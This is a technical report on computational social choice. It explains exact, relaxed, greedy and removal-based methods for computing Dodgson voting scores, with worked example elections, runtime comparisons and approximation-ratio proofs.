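| Dodgson Clone | 1.5 and 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Dodgson Relaxed | 2 and 1 | 8 |
| Dodgson Relaxed and Rounded | 2 and 1, with the final score rounded up | 8 |

Dodgson Clone, the oldest of the three, goes back to a 1977 proposal by Fishburn. Its score is also the lowest number obtainable by replacing each voter with k identical voters, computing the Dodgson score and dividing by k. For example, doubling the three ballots gives six voters, and a* can tie with b by gaining three ballots and with c by gaining one. This takes three swaps on each copy of ballot 2 and five on one copy of ballot 1, for a total of 11, and dividing by two gives 5.5.

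Copying the whole electorate therefore never changes the Dodgson Clone winner, although it can change the Dodgson winner. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) describes Dodgson Clone as Dodgson's rule for a continuum of voters, where any fraction of a group can change its ballots. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel showed in 2003 that the Dodgson Clone winner can be found in polynomial time.

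Dodgson Relaxed requires a whole number of gains against each rival, so it loses this immunity to copying but comes closer to the Dodgson score. Rounding it up brings it closer still, because the Dodgson score is a whole number and a lower bound of 4.5 means it is at least 5. None of the three scores can exceed the Dodgson score under the tie definition. Caragiannis and colleagues instead multiply the relaxed minimum by H_(m−1), so their estimate is never too low.

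McCabe-Dansted compared the relaxed rules with exact results in 43 million random elections, with up to 25 candidates and 85 voters. Some came from impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely and voters are independent. Others came from urn models, in which each ranking becomes more likely once a voter has cast it, so voters tend to agree. Dodgson Relaxed and Rounded missed the Dodgson winner once, in one of the 10,000 impartial-culture elections with 25 candidates and five voters. Adding up the deficits gave the wrong winner in 13% of those 10,000 elections.

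Without rounding, the relaxed rule chose a different set of tied winners in 25 elections, all with at least 15 candidates. In 23 of these, it chose only some of the tied Dodgson winners. McCabe-Dansted counts this as an advantage, since a fractional difference in score seems a fairer way to break a tie than the first voter's ballot.

The relaxed and exact scores were also close. McCabe-Dansted found no difference with 3 or 5 candidates, differences of at most 0.5 with 7, 9 or 15, and differences of up to 2 with 25. These ballots were random, and random ballots rarely have the same long blocks of fillers in a candidate's way as the example with scores of 203 and 153.

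McCabe-Dansted also shows that, for every profile, all three scores are within (m − 1)!·(m − 1)·e swaps of the Dodgson score. The proof starts from the best fractional solution and groups the ballots that have the same rivals above a* in the same order. For each group and each j, it rounds up the number of ballots on which a* moves up at least j places. The rounded numbers still describe a possible set of pushes, no gain is lost, and each rounding adds less than one swap. The bound follows because there are fewer than (m − 1)!·e groups and at most m − 1 values of j.

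For five candidates, this bound is less than 261 swaps, regardless of the number of voters. In a national election, the leading candidates' scores would normally differ by far more, and then the relaxed winner must be the Dodgson winner. But the bound grows to about 8.9 million for ten candidates. With 25 candidates and five voters, it is about 4 × 10²⁵, although no score in such an election can exceed 120. As Caragiannis and colleagues point out, an error bound of this kind is meaningful only when there are very few candidates.

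### How long exact solutions take

Integer programming software typically starts by solving the relaxation. If the solution consists of whole numbers, it is the exact answer. If not, the software picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, for example by fixing that variable at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other. It then solves the relaxation of each part and discards any part whose lower bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. When the relaxed and exact scores are nearly always equal, little splitting should be needed.

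McCabe-Dansted also avoided computing most of the scores. The procedure first adds up each candidate's deficits, which gives a quick lower bound on that candidate's score. It then computes the exact score of the candidate with the lowest bound, and moves on to the next-lowest bound until some exact score is below all the remaining bounds. It rarely has to solve more than one or two integer programs.

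With the free solver GLPK on a 2.8 GHz processor in 2006, this procedure found the winner under impartial culture in the following times:

| Candidates | Voters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 2.8 ms |
| 25 | 85 | 102 ms |
| 5 | 1,025 | 20.6 ms |
| 45 | 45 | 0.3 s |
| 111 | 111 | 12.9 s |
| 255 | 255 | 853 s |

The text of the thesis gives a time of about 10 milliseconds for 1,025 voters, half the figure in its table. When the numbers of candidates and voters were equal, the time grew roughly as their 4.3rd power, so doubling both numbers multiplied the time by about 19. This growth is far slower than the worst-case bounds, though McCabe-Dansted warns that rare, very hard elections could raise the average time.

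The experiment in *Drawing a Map of Elections* used the commercial solver CPLEX, running on a single thread of a 2.7 GHz processor. It covered 480 elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, from 18 statistical cultures, or random models for generating ballots. The average running time was between 213 and 281 seconds for all but two of the cultures. The table shows those two and a few of the others.

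| Statistical culture | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Urn | 30.0 s | 35.1 s |
| Single-crossing | 235.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Impartial culture | 251.4 s | 17.2 s |
| Single-peaked (Conitzer's model) | 252.7 s | 14.9 s |
| Single-peaked (Walsh's model) | 281.1 s | 5.1 s |
| Caterpillar group-separable | 513.0 s | 106.1 s |

These times are much longer than those from 2006. McCabe-Dansted's fitted curve predicts about 9 seconds for an election of this size. The newer experiment probably took longer because it computed the score of every candidate. More than half of its elections, including almost all the single-crossing and caterpillar ones, had a Condorcet winner, which a check of the head-to-head votes would have found almost immediately. An average of 251 seconds for 100 candidates is about 2.5 seconds per score.

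This also helps explain why structure did not make elections easier to solve. On single-peaked ballots, the score is the sum of the deficits, but a general solver does not use this fact and solves the same large program as for random ballots. Structure reduces the time only if it makes the program smaller or its relaxation easier to solve. Urn elections may have been so fast to solve because they contain many repeated ballots, which can be grouped. The amount of repetition varied between urn elections, which would also explain the large spread in their times.

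The slowest elections were highly structured, such as those from the caterpillar model. In this model, the candidates have a fixed sequence. Each voter places the first candidate at the top or bottom of the ballot, then places the second at the top or bottom of the remaining positions, and so on. *Drawing a Map of Elections* does not explain why these elections took so long.

One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the solver has too many equally good choices in these elections. The first candidate in the sequence is last on about half of the ballots. If that is one ballot too many, the candidate trails all 99 rivals and must move from last to first on one of the ballots where it is last, but any of them will do. Such symmetry often slows solvers, because they may explore many equivalent solutions.

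### Searching without an integer program

*Efficient Dodgson-Score Calculation Using Heuristics and Parallel Computing* (Recknagel and Besold, 2015) tries direct search instead. It compares five methods, starting with a baseline that generates and stores every possible list of pushes before checking them. The best method, iterative cost raise, checks all lists of pushes that total zero places, then all that total one place, and so on. The first list that makes the candidate win therefore gives the score.

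Recknagel and Besold ran each method on 1,000 random elections with eight voters and five candidates. Iterative cost raise took 1.2 seconds on average to compute all five scores, while a simple depth-first search, which follows each branch of possibilities to its end before trying the next, took 2.0 seconds. The gain was smaller than they had expected because a single candidate with a high score could take up most of the computing time.

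The parallel versions search for all the candidates' scores at once and stop working on a candidate when another has won with a lower score. This reduced the average time for iterative cost raise to 5 milliseconds, compared with 18 seconds for the baseline. Most of the improvement seems to come from looking only for the winner, since the average number of calls to the core function fell from 55,706 to 407.

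Within a preset time limit, the best parallel method could handle elections ranging from 3 voters and 172 candidates to 92 voters and 4 candidates. Recknagel and Besold left a comparison with integer programming for future work. Nine years earlier, McCabe-Dansted's program had taken only about 6 milliseconds for 129 voters and 5 candidates, although the computers differed.

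## How does the sequential greedy algorithm work, and how wrong can it be?

The sequential greedy algorithm needs only counting and division, whereas exact methods need a solver or a search that may take very long. It starts from the real ballots, repeatedly makes the push that uses the fewest swaps per live rival overtaken, and stops when the candidate beats everyone. The total number of swaps is never below the Dodgson score, because these swaps make the candidate win. It can be higher, but is at most H_(m−1) times the score, where H_(m−1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(m − 1).

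### The steps

Caragiannis and colleagues define the algorithm for a candidate a* as follows:

1. Work out the deficit against each rival to find the live ones.
2. For every possible push on every ballot, divide its cost by the number of live rivals that a* would newly overtake.
3. Make the push with the lowest result. If several pushes tie, choose any of them.
4. Reduce the deficit by one for each live rival that a* has just overtaken. A rival whose deficit reaches zero is no longer live.
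5. If any rival is still live, return to step 2. Otherwise, return the total number of places a* has moved up.

Step 2 measures the distance from a*'s position on the original ballot, even if a* has already moved up on that ballot. If a* has climbed two places and the next live rival is three places further up, the distance to that rival is five, not three. The total in step 5 counts each place only once.

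In the three-ballot election, a* needs to move above b on two more ballots and above c on one more. The table shows the number of swaps per live rival for each useful push.

| Push | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 1, two places (passes c) | 2 (chosen) | – | – |
| Ballot 1, five places (passes b and c) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ballot 2, three places (passes b) | 3 | 3 (chosen) | – |
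| Ballot 3, four places (passes b) | 4 | 4 | 4 (chosen) |
| Ballot 3, five places (passes b and c) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

The algorithm returns 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, one more than the Dodgson score of 8.

The greedy algorithm first goes wrong in round 1, when it overtakes c alone because that takes only two swaps. Both of the best solutions overtake c with a five-place push that also passes b. Once c is no longer live, a five-place push gains only one vote that a* still needs, so it takes 5 swaps per needed vote instead of 2.5.

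The algorithm could still have reached 8 in round 3. a* had already moved up two places on ballot 1, so three more swaps there would have taken it past b. But the algorithm counted all five places and chose the four-place push on ballot 3 instead. Even then, one more swap on ballot 3 would take a* past c and make the two swaps on ballot 1 unnecessary. The algorithm cannot make this improvement because it never undoes a swap.

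### Counting only the extra swaps

Covey and Homan use a version that updates the ballots after each push and counts only the additional swaps. In the three-ballot election, this version also starts by moving a* past c on ballot 1. Passing b then takes three more swaps on ballot 1, three on ballot 2 or four on ballot 3, so it chooses ballots 1 and 2 and returns 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

The sequential greedy algorithm can be explained as an auction. An election official offers every voter the same payment for each vote that the candidate gains, and raises the offer until the candidate wins. Voters accept when the payment covers the number of swaps they have to make. In the example, voter 1 moves the candidate, a*, past c when the offer reaches 2. At an offer of 3, voters 1 and 2 both move a* past b, and the payments add up to 8.

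Counting only the extra swaps is not always better, because it can also make the algorithm choose badly. In the following election, f1 to f13 are fillers and a* has a deficit of 1 against each of b, c and e.

| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* | Useful pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, f1, f2, c, f3, a* | 2 places for c, 5 for b and c |
| 2 | b, e, f4, f5, f6, f7, f8, a* | 6 places for e, 7 for b and e |
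| 3 | c, e, f9, f10, f11, f12, f13, a* | 6 places for e, 7 for c and e |

Both versions first pass c on ballot 1, using two swaps. The version that counts from the current position then passes b on the same ballot, because this takes three more swaps, compared with 3.5 per rival for the seven-place push on ballot 2. It still needs six swaps to pass e, so it returns 11. The version that counts from the original position counts five swaps for passing b on ballot 1, so it chooses the push on ballot 2 and returns 9, which is the Dodgson score.

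Neither version is always better, but both are fast and neither underestimates the Dodgson score, so we can run both and keep the lower answer.

Covey and Homan proved that the marginal-cost version takes O(N² log N) time, where N is the length of the input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the running time. The program keeps at most n(m − 1) possible pushes in a queue ordered by swaps per unit of gain. It makes each swap at most once. It reorders the whole queue whenever a rival stops being live, which can happen at most m − 1 times.

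They also proved that its answer is at most ln m + 1 times the Dodgson score. The proof pairs each gain the algorithm makes with a gain against the same rival in an optimal solution, then compares how many swaps each accounts for. In *Improving Dodgson scoring techniques*, Covey (2009) calls the algorithm MCDodgsonScore and describes it as optimal, which is true only up to a constant factor.

### Why the error cannot exceed H_(m−1)

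To show that greedy never returns more than H_(m−1) times the Dodgson score, we need a lower bound on the score. The dual program provides one by giving each live rival a weight and each ballot an allowance. Suppose that, for every possible push, the total weight of the live rivals it passes is at most the push's length plus the ballot's allowance. Then add up the weights of the gains a* needs, counting a rival's weight once for each gain needed over that rival, and subtract all the allowances. The Dodgson score is at least the result.

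Caragiannis and colleagues take the prices from the greedy algorithm's choices, a technique called dual fitting. We can follow the proof's four steps in the three-ballot election.

**We split each push into charges.** We divide the length of each push, in places, equally among the live rivals that a* newly overtakes, so each needed gain has one charge. The gain against c has a charge of 2, and the two gains against b have charges of 3 and 4. The charges add up to 9, the number of swaps that greedy returned. If the algorithm pushes a* up the same ballot twice, the charges count some places twice, so their sum can be higher than the number greedy returns, but never lower.

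The charges never fall from one round to the next, because the number of swaps in a push is fixed and the number of live rivals it would newly overtake can only go down. The last gain against each rival therefore has the highest charge of all the gains against that rival.

We set the price of a gain against each rival to the last charge for that rival, which is 4 for b and 2 for c. The first gain against b had a charge of only 3, so its price is 1 too high, and we give ballot 2, where a* made that gain, an allowance of 1 to correct this. In general, a ballot's allowance is the sum of these differences for all the gains made on it. The total price minus the allowances is 4 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 9, which is again the sum of the charges.

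These prices are not yet low enough for every push:

| Push | Value of live rivals passed | Length plus allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot 1, two places | 2 | 2 |
| Ballot 1, five places | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 |
| Ballot 2, three places | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Ballot 3, four places | 4 | 4 |
| Ballot 3, five places | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 |

The two five-place pushes break the rule, because they pass rivals worth 6.

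We now work out how far a push can break the rule. Any push of length k passes some number s of rivals who were live at the start. If a* gained a vote from one of these rivals on this ballot, subtracting the allowance reduces that rival's price to the charge for that gain. Otherwise, the price is the rival's last charge. So each rival contributes only one charge.

Now put these s charges in the order in which the algorithm made them. Just before the first charge, all s rivals were still live and a* had not overtaken any of them on this ballot. The algorithm could therefore have made this push at a cost of k/s per rival. Since it chose the cheapest option, the first charge is at most k/s. Before the second charge, at least s − 1 of the rivals were still available, so that charge is at most k/(s − 1). This continues up to the last charge, which is at most k. Together, the charges are at most

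k/s + k/(s − 1) + ... + k/2 + k = k × H_s.

For example, if a push of 12 places passes four live rivals, their charges are at most 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 25.

**Divide by the harmonic number.** No push can pass more than m − 1 rivals, so H_s is at most H_(m−1). If we divide all the prices and allowances by H_(m−1), every push obeys the rule. The total price minus the allowances is now the sum of the charges divided by H_(m−1), and this cannot exceed the Dodgson score. Multiplying by H_(m−1) gives the guarantee:

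greedy answer ≤ sum of charges ≤ H_(m−1) × Dodgson score.

*Set Cover Revisited* gives the same argument for ordinary set cover. That version needs no allowances because a cover only has to include each element once, whereas in a Dodgson election a* may have to overtake the same rival on many ballots and can do so only once on each.

The same proof gives the marginal-cost version the H_(m−1) guarantee, which is slightly stronger than ln m + 1. The limits k/s, k/(s − 1) and so on still hold because moving to a given place on a ballot never takes more swaps from the current position than from the original one. The charges still cannot fall. If gains from the next few places on a ballot took fewer swaps per rival than the push just made there, a longer push would also have taken fewer swaps per rival, and the algorithm would have chosen it at once.

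| Candidates | H_(m−1) | ln m + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 5.18 | 5.61 |

Neither guarantee depends on the number of voters. With ten candidates, the greedy algorithm returns at most 2.83 times the Dodgson score, whether there are ten voters or ten million.

### A better bound for one election

The three-ballot election has eleven candidates, so the general guarantee is a factor of H_10, or about 2.93. Since greedy returns 9, the guarantee implies only that the Dodgson score is at least 9/2.93, or about 3.1, and so at least 4, but we can find a better bound.

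The last step of the proof allowed one push to pass as many as m − 1 live rivals. In this election, no push passes more than two, so we can divide by H_2 = 1.5 instead, and the score must be at least 9/1.5 = 6. The same improvement exists for set cover, where the greedy guarantee is H_d, with d the size of the largest set, according to algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*.

We can get a tighter bound by using the values assigned in this run to find the smallest divisor that makes every push obey the rule. The worst pushes use five swaps to pass rivals whose values total 6, so dividing by 6/5 = 1.2 is enough. The lower bound becomes 9/1.2 = 7.5, and since the score is a whole number, it must be at least 8. We therefore know, without using a solver, that the score is either 8 or 9. The same calculation works after any greedy run, and it can show that an answer is nearly exact even when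 the general guarantee is weak.

### The LP-based algorithm

The proof compares greedy with the minimum of the linear relaxation, which allows fractional pushes, and not just with the Dodgson score. Karanikolas, in *The Approximability of Dodgson Elections*, sets out the argument as a chain of inequalities. With greedy included, it is

relaxed minimum ≤ Dodgson score ≤ greedy answer ≤ H_(m−1) × relaxed minimum.

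This leads to a second algorithm, which Caragiannis and colleagues call LP-based (LP stands for linear programming). It solves the relaxation, multiplies the minimum by H_(m−1) and returns the result. By the chain, this estimate is at least the Dodgson score and at most H_(m−1) times it.

The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but their usual errors can differ greatly. In the three-ballot election, the relaxed minimum is 8, so the LP-based algorithm returns 8 × 2.93, about 23.4, while greedy returns 9. Multiplying by H_(m−1) produces the largest error the guarantee allows whenever the relaxation gives the exact score, as it usually did in McCabe-Dansted's random elections.

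Multiplying every candidate's relaxed minimum by the same number doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the choice of winner. The unmultiplied minimum is usually a much better estimate of the score, but it can be too low. The greedy algorithm also produces a list of swaps that makes the candidate win, while the LP-based algorithm produces only a number.

In their 2009 conference paper, Caragiannis and colleagues gave a randomised algorithm that chooses actual swaps by treating the fractions in the relaxed solution as probabilities. If the solution makes half of a three-place push, for example, the algorithm makes the whole push with probability ½. It repeats these random choices several times for every ballot and keeps the longest push chosen on each.

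In any one repetition, the chance of gaining too few votes against a given rival is below ½. The algorithm runs α log₂ m repetitions, where α is a constant. With α = 2, which is enough for four or more candidates, the chance that a* fails to beat some rival at the end is at most ¼. The chance that the total exceeds 4α log₂ m times the score is also at most ¼. The algorithm therefore finds a valid solution within a factor of 8 log₂ m of the score at least half the time.

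For eleven candidates, this factor is about 28, compared with 2.93 for greedy. One can check the result and try again if it fails, but the later LP-based algorithm is deterministic and has a much better guarantee.

### A candidate who moves up can get a worse score

A lower Dodgson score is better, so moving a candidate up on some ballots should never increase that candidate's score, a property called score monotonicity. The exact Dodgson score has it, because any solution that worked before still works if we leave out the swaps the voters have already made.

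Greedy does not have this property. Caragiannis and colleagues show this with an election that has six voters and 22 candidates: a*, four live rivals (r1 to r4) and 17 fillers. Each rival ranks above a* on three ballots, so a* needs one more vote against each. The voters then move a* up two places on each of ballots 3 to 6, which leaves every deficit unchanged.

| Ballot | Live rivals above a* | Places to pass them before | Places to pass them after |
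|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | r1, r2, r3, r4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | r4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | r3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | r2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | r1 | 3 | 1 |

Before the change, moving a* to the top of ballot 2 passes all four rivals with seven swaps, or 1.75 per rival. Every other push takes more swaps per rival, so the greedy algorithm chooses this one and returns 7, the exact score.

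After the change, a* can pass r1 on ballot 6 with one swap. Greedy makes that push first, which leaves only three live rivals for the long push on ballot 2. The long push now takes 7/3, or about 2.33, swaps per live rival, so greedy passes r2 with two swaps instead. The long push then takes 3.5 swaps per live rival, so greedy passes r3 with three. Only r4 is left, and greedy passes it with four swaps because the long push would take seven. Greedy returns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, although the long push alone would still have made a* the winner with seven.

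The voters moved a* up eight places in total, but its greedy score rose from 7 to 10. The marginal-cost version gives the same scores because it never returns to a ballot in this example. If another candidate had a greedy score of 8 both before and after the change, a* would beat that candidate before the change and lose to them after it.

The LP-based score cannot rise in this way. Suppose a voter moves a* up t places. We can take the old relaxed solution, shorten each push on that ballot by t places and drop any push of t places or fewer, which does not increase the total number of swaps. We may lose some of the gains against the rivals a* passed in that move, but at most one against each, because the fractions on a ballot add up to no more than 1. The move itself reduced each of those deficits by one, so the new solution still works. In the six-ballot election, the relaxed minimum is 7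 and the LP-based algorithm returns 7 × H_21, or about 25.5, both before and after the change.

Score monotonicity does not ensure that a winner who moves up still wins. If a voter ranks x above y above z, moving y above x may not help y, who may already beat x, but it leaves z with one fewer candidate to pass before overtaking x. Caragiannis and colleagues note that a winner can therefore lose by moving up under the greedy rule, the LP-based rule and Dodgson's own rule. *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by adding certain candidates to the set of winners, using up to m² linear programs to find them. The resulting rule has a guarantee of 2H_(m−1).

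### How bad greedy can get

In the six-ballot example, greedy's answer is 10/7 (about 1.43) times the Dodgson score. We can make this ratio larger by choosing the swap counts more carefully.

Suppose a* again needs one more vote against each of four rivals. It can pass them on separate ballots for 3, 4, 6 and 12 swaps, or pass all four on one ballot for 13. The separate push is always slightly cheaper per rival:

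| Live rivals left | Cost of the next separate push | Cost per rival of the joint push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 13/4 = 3.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 13/2 = 6.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 |

Greedy makes all four separate pushes and returns 25, while the Dodgson score is 13, a ratio of about 1.92. Each choice saves at most one swap per rival compared with the joint push, and each of the first three raises the number of swaps per rival that the joint push would need in the next round.

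If the joint push took 12 swaps instead of 13, it would tie with the separate push in every round, and the answer would depend on how greedy breaks ties. Greedy could make the joint push in the first round and return 12, or make the separate pushes and return 25. Since 25 is exactly H_4 times 12, the bound based on the number of live rivals cannot be lowered and still hold for every election.

The swap counts come from a standard example for set cover, described in *A Family of Tight Inputs*. The example extends to s rivals. Let K be a number divisible by every number from 1 to s. The separate pushes take K/s, K/(s − 1), and so on up to K swaps, and the joint push takes K + 1. Greedy uses K × H_s swaps in total.

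| Live rivals | K | Greedy | Dodgson score | Ratio | H_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 25 | 13 | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 60 | 137 | 61 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 60 | 147 | 61 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2,520 | 7,381 | 2,521 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

The ratio gets very close to H_s, where s is the number of live rivals, but the general guarantee depends on all m candidates, including the fillers needed for such long pushes. With K = 12 and the same arrangement of six ballots, the election needs at least 20 fillers, bringing the total to at least 25 candidates. With 25 candidates, the general guarantee is H_24, or about 3.78, almost twice the actual ratio.

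Shorter pushes need fewer fillers. We can set K equal to the number of live rivals and round the costs down to whole numbers. With four live rivals, the separate pushes cost 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the joint push costs 5. Only three fillers, f1 to f3, are needed:

| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | r4, r3, r2, r1, f3, a* |
| 2 | r4, r3, r2, r1, f2, a* |
| 3 | r4, f1, f2, f3, a* |
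| 4 | r3, f1, a* |
| 5 | r2, a* |
| 6 | r1, a* |

The greedy algorithm moves the candidate past r1 and r2 on ballots 6 and 5, then past r3 on ballot 4 and r4 on ballot 3. It returns a score of 8, although 5 swaps on ballot 1 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.6 with only eight candidates.

The same design with 100 live rivals needs 99 fillers and 198 voters. On 98 ballots, all the live rivals and one filler are above a*. Each live rival is also above a* on one separate ballot. The Dodgson score is 101, but greedy returns 482, or 4.77 times as much. With 200 candidates, the general guaranteed ratio is at most H_199, or about 5.87.

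As this design grows, the ratio stays about 1.1 below the guarantee, so a better proof could improve greedy's guarantee by at most about that much. The known limit for all fast methods is about ½ ln m, and a fast method that came close to it would have to choose its swaps differently from greedy.

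## Is it better to add swaps or to remove surplus ones?

Sequential greedy never takes back a swap, which is how it came to return 9 for the three-ballot election when 8 swaps are enough. The opposite approach is to begin with far too many swaps and take back those that a* can do without. Call this removal greedy:

1. Move a* to the top of every ballot, so that it beats everyone.
2. Find every way of moving a* back down on one ballot, no lower than its original place, that leaves it beating every rival.
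3. Make one of these moves, following a fixed rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such move is left, then return the number of places a* is still above its original positions.

No one seems to have published or measured a removal algorithm for the Dodgson score. The greedy algorithms of Caragiannis and colleagues and of Covey and Homan both add swaps. The definition above and the Dodgson examples and bounds below are therefore new calculations made for this report.

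In the three-ballot election, moving a* to the top of every ballot takes 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 swaps. It is then ahead of b and c on all three ballots but needs to be ahead of each on only two, so it has one surplus vote against each. Undoing all the swaps on ballot 1 uses up both surplus votes and leaves 8 swaps, the exact score. Undoing those on ballot 3 instead also leaves 8. But if the swaps on ballot 2 are undone first, only one more can be saved, by moving a* below c on ballot 3, which leaves 9.

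### Which push to undo first

There are at least two natural rules for choosing the move in step 3. A largest-first rule chooses the move that saves the most swaps. A per-rival rule, the mirror image of sequential greedy, chooses the move that saves the most swaps per live rival given up, where "live" refers to the original ballots.

Largest-first reaches 8 swaps in the three-ballot election because the pushes on ballots 1 and 3 are the longest. The per-rival rule is tied between undoing the push on ballot 2 and shortening a*'s push on ballot 1 from five places to two, since both save three swaps and lose only b. The result is 9 swaps if the rule starts with ballot 2 and 8 if it starts with ballot 1.

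The per-rival rule has the advantage in the six-ballot election where sequential greedy chooses badly. After the voters have moved a* up, the full pushes take 9, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 swaps, or 26 in total. Each of the four live rivals is above a* on ballots 1 and 2 and on one of the other four ballots, and a* needs to overtake each rival only once.

Largest-first undoes ballot 1 and then ballot 2. The four short pushes are now all necessary, so it stops at 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, the same wrong answer as sequential greedy. The per-rival rule proceeds as follows:

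| Push undone | Swaps saved per live rival | Swaps left |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot 3 | 4 | 22 |
| Ballot 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Ballot 1 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 10 |
| Ballot 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Ballot 6 | 1 | 7 |

Only the seven-place push on ballot 2 remains, which gives the exact score of 7. Largest-first does even worse on the original version of this election, where the short pushes take 6, 5, 4 and 3 swaps. It returns 18 there, while sequential greedy and the per-rival rule both return 7.

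### How far removal can go wrong

The per-rival rule can also fail badly. In the next election, a* has a deficit of 1 against each of p1, p2, p3, q1, q2 and q3, and f1 to f4 are fillers.

| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | p1, q1, q2, q3, f1, a* |
| 2 | p2, q1, q2, q3, f1, a* |
| 3 | p3, q1, q2, q3, f2, a* |
| 4 | p1, p2, p3, f3, f4, a* |
| 5 | p1, p2, p3, f3, f4, a* |

Every full push takes five swaps. On ballots 4 and 5 it passes three live rivals, or 1.67 swaps per rival, compared with 1.25 on ballots 1 to 3. Partial moves save only one swap per rival, so the rule undoes the full pushes on ballots 4 and 5. After that, a* needs ballot 1 to beat p1, ballot 2 to beat p2 and ballot 3 to beat p3. Each of those rivals is at the top of its ballot, so the rule cannot lower a* on any of the three and ends with 15 swaps.

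The Dodgson score is 9: four places on ballot 1 pass all the q's, and five on ballot 4 pass all the p's. Sequential greedy returns 9 or 10, depending on which of the first three ballots it starts with. (One more filler on ballots 4 and 5 would make largest-first undo them first too. It would then return 15 when the score is 10.)

The error grows with the size of the election. With 100 p's and 100 q's, 100 ballots like the first three and 99 like the last two, four fillers are still enough, so there are 205 candidates. The per-rival rule keeps 100 pushes of 102 places each and returns 10,200, but the Dodgson score is 203. The ratio is about 50, whereas sequential greedy guarantees a ratio of at most H_204, or about 5.9. In larger elections of this design, the ratio is roughly a quarter of the number of candidates, so no logarithmic guarantee can hold for the per-rival rule.

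A weaker guarantee holds whatever rule step 3 uses: the total number of swaps is at most m − 1 times the Dodgson score. When removal stops, a* cannot move down on any ballot, so on each ballot where it is still pushed up, it has no surplus vote against the topmost rival it has passed. We assign each remaining push to that rival. Each rival is assigned at most as many pushes as its original deficit, so the number of pushes is at most the sum of the deficits. That sum is at most the Dodgson score, because one swap reduces the sum by at most one. The guarantee follows because each push moves a* up at most m − 1 places.

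With 25 candidates, this allows an answer up to 24 times the minimum, compared with 3.78 times for sequential greedy. A better rule for choosing which swaps to undo might have a much stronger guarantee, but nobody appears to have proved one.

### Adding first and trimming afterwards

Removal has a more modest use in set cover, where it cleans up a solution found by another method. *Relaxation Heuristics for the Set Covering Problem* (Umetani and Yagiura, 2007) describes a "reverse delete step". After greedy has covered every element, this step goes back through the chosen sets, starting with the latest, and drops any set whose elements are all covered by the other remaining sets.

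The same step works for Dodgson scores, as this small election shows. Candidate a* has a deficit of 1 against b and against c.

| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, a* |
| 2 | c, b, f1, a* |
| 3 | c, f2, f3, f4, a* |

Sequential greedy moves the candidate past b on ballot 1 with one swap, then past c on ballot 2 with three swaps, for a total of 4. The swaps on ballot 2 also move the candidate past b, so the swap on ballot 1 is unnecessary. Removing it gives the exact score of 3.

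Trimming never raises the answer, and a* still wins afterwards, so the H_(m−1) guarantee holds. But trimming does not always lower the answer. In the original three-ballot election, sequential greedy's pushes of 2, 3 and 4 places contain no surplus vote, so the answer stays at 9. In the six-ballot election, it stays at 10 because each of the four pushes passes a different rival. Lowering it to 7 would require adding a long push before removing the short ones.

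For some covering problems, removing the surplus affects the proven bound as well as the solution. *The Primal-Dual Greedy Algorithm for Weighted Covering Problems* (2017) includes a phase that lowers variables in reverse order while the solution remains valid, much as one would shorten pushes. For one class of problems, the same kind of analysis without this phase gives an approximation factor at least as large as the number of variables.

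Umetani and Yagiura's experiments also suggest that selecting too many sets and then deleting some can help. They compared greedy with a rounding method that solves the linear relaxation, selects every set whose fraction exceeds a very small threshold, and then deletes redundant sets, starting with those with the smallest fractions. Greedy also ended with a deletion step. It found lower-cost covers on average in nine of eleven standard classes of test problems, but rounding did better on all seven crew-scheduling problems from an Italian railway. On one of these, greedy's cover had a cost of 1,358 and rounding's 1,186, while the relaxation gave a lower bound of 1,055.

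Umetani and Yagiura attribute the railway result to ties. The sets cost only 1 or 2, so many of them ranked equally under the greedy rule. Ties could cause similar trouble in elections with many similar ballots, although a Dodgson version of this rounding method remains untested.

### Removal in other problems

Greedy removal has a proven advantage in the k-median problem, which is to open k facilities that minimize the total distance from n points to their nearest facility. In *The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem*, Chrobak, Kenyon and Young start with a facility at every point and repeatedly close the one whose removal increases the total least, until k remain. The final total is at most 2H_(n−k) times the optimum, while the total from opening facilities one at a time can exceed the optimum by a factor proportional to n.

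The proof bounds how much each closure adds to the total. When j facilities are open, at least j − k of them are not the nearest to any of the k best locations. Closing whichever of these adds least increases the total by at most 2/(j − k) times the optimal total, and summing this from j = n down to k + 1 gives the harmonic number.

The ranking reverses in the k-center problem, where the aim is to minimise the longest distance instead of the total. The usual greedy algorithm, which adds facilities, is within a factor of 2 of the minimum, but Hershkowitz and Kehne (2018) proved in *Reverse Greedy is Bad for k-Center* that the worst-case ratio for removal is between 2k − 2 and 2k. Removal can close outlying facilities one after another until the last k are all in one tight cluster. They note that their bad example is fragile, and that removal stays within a factor of 2 if the best clusters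 are far enough apart.

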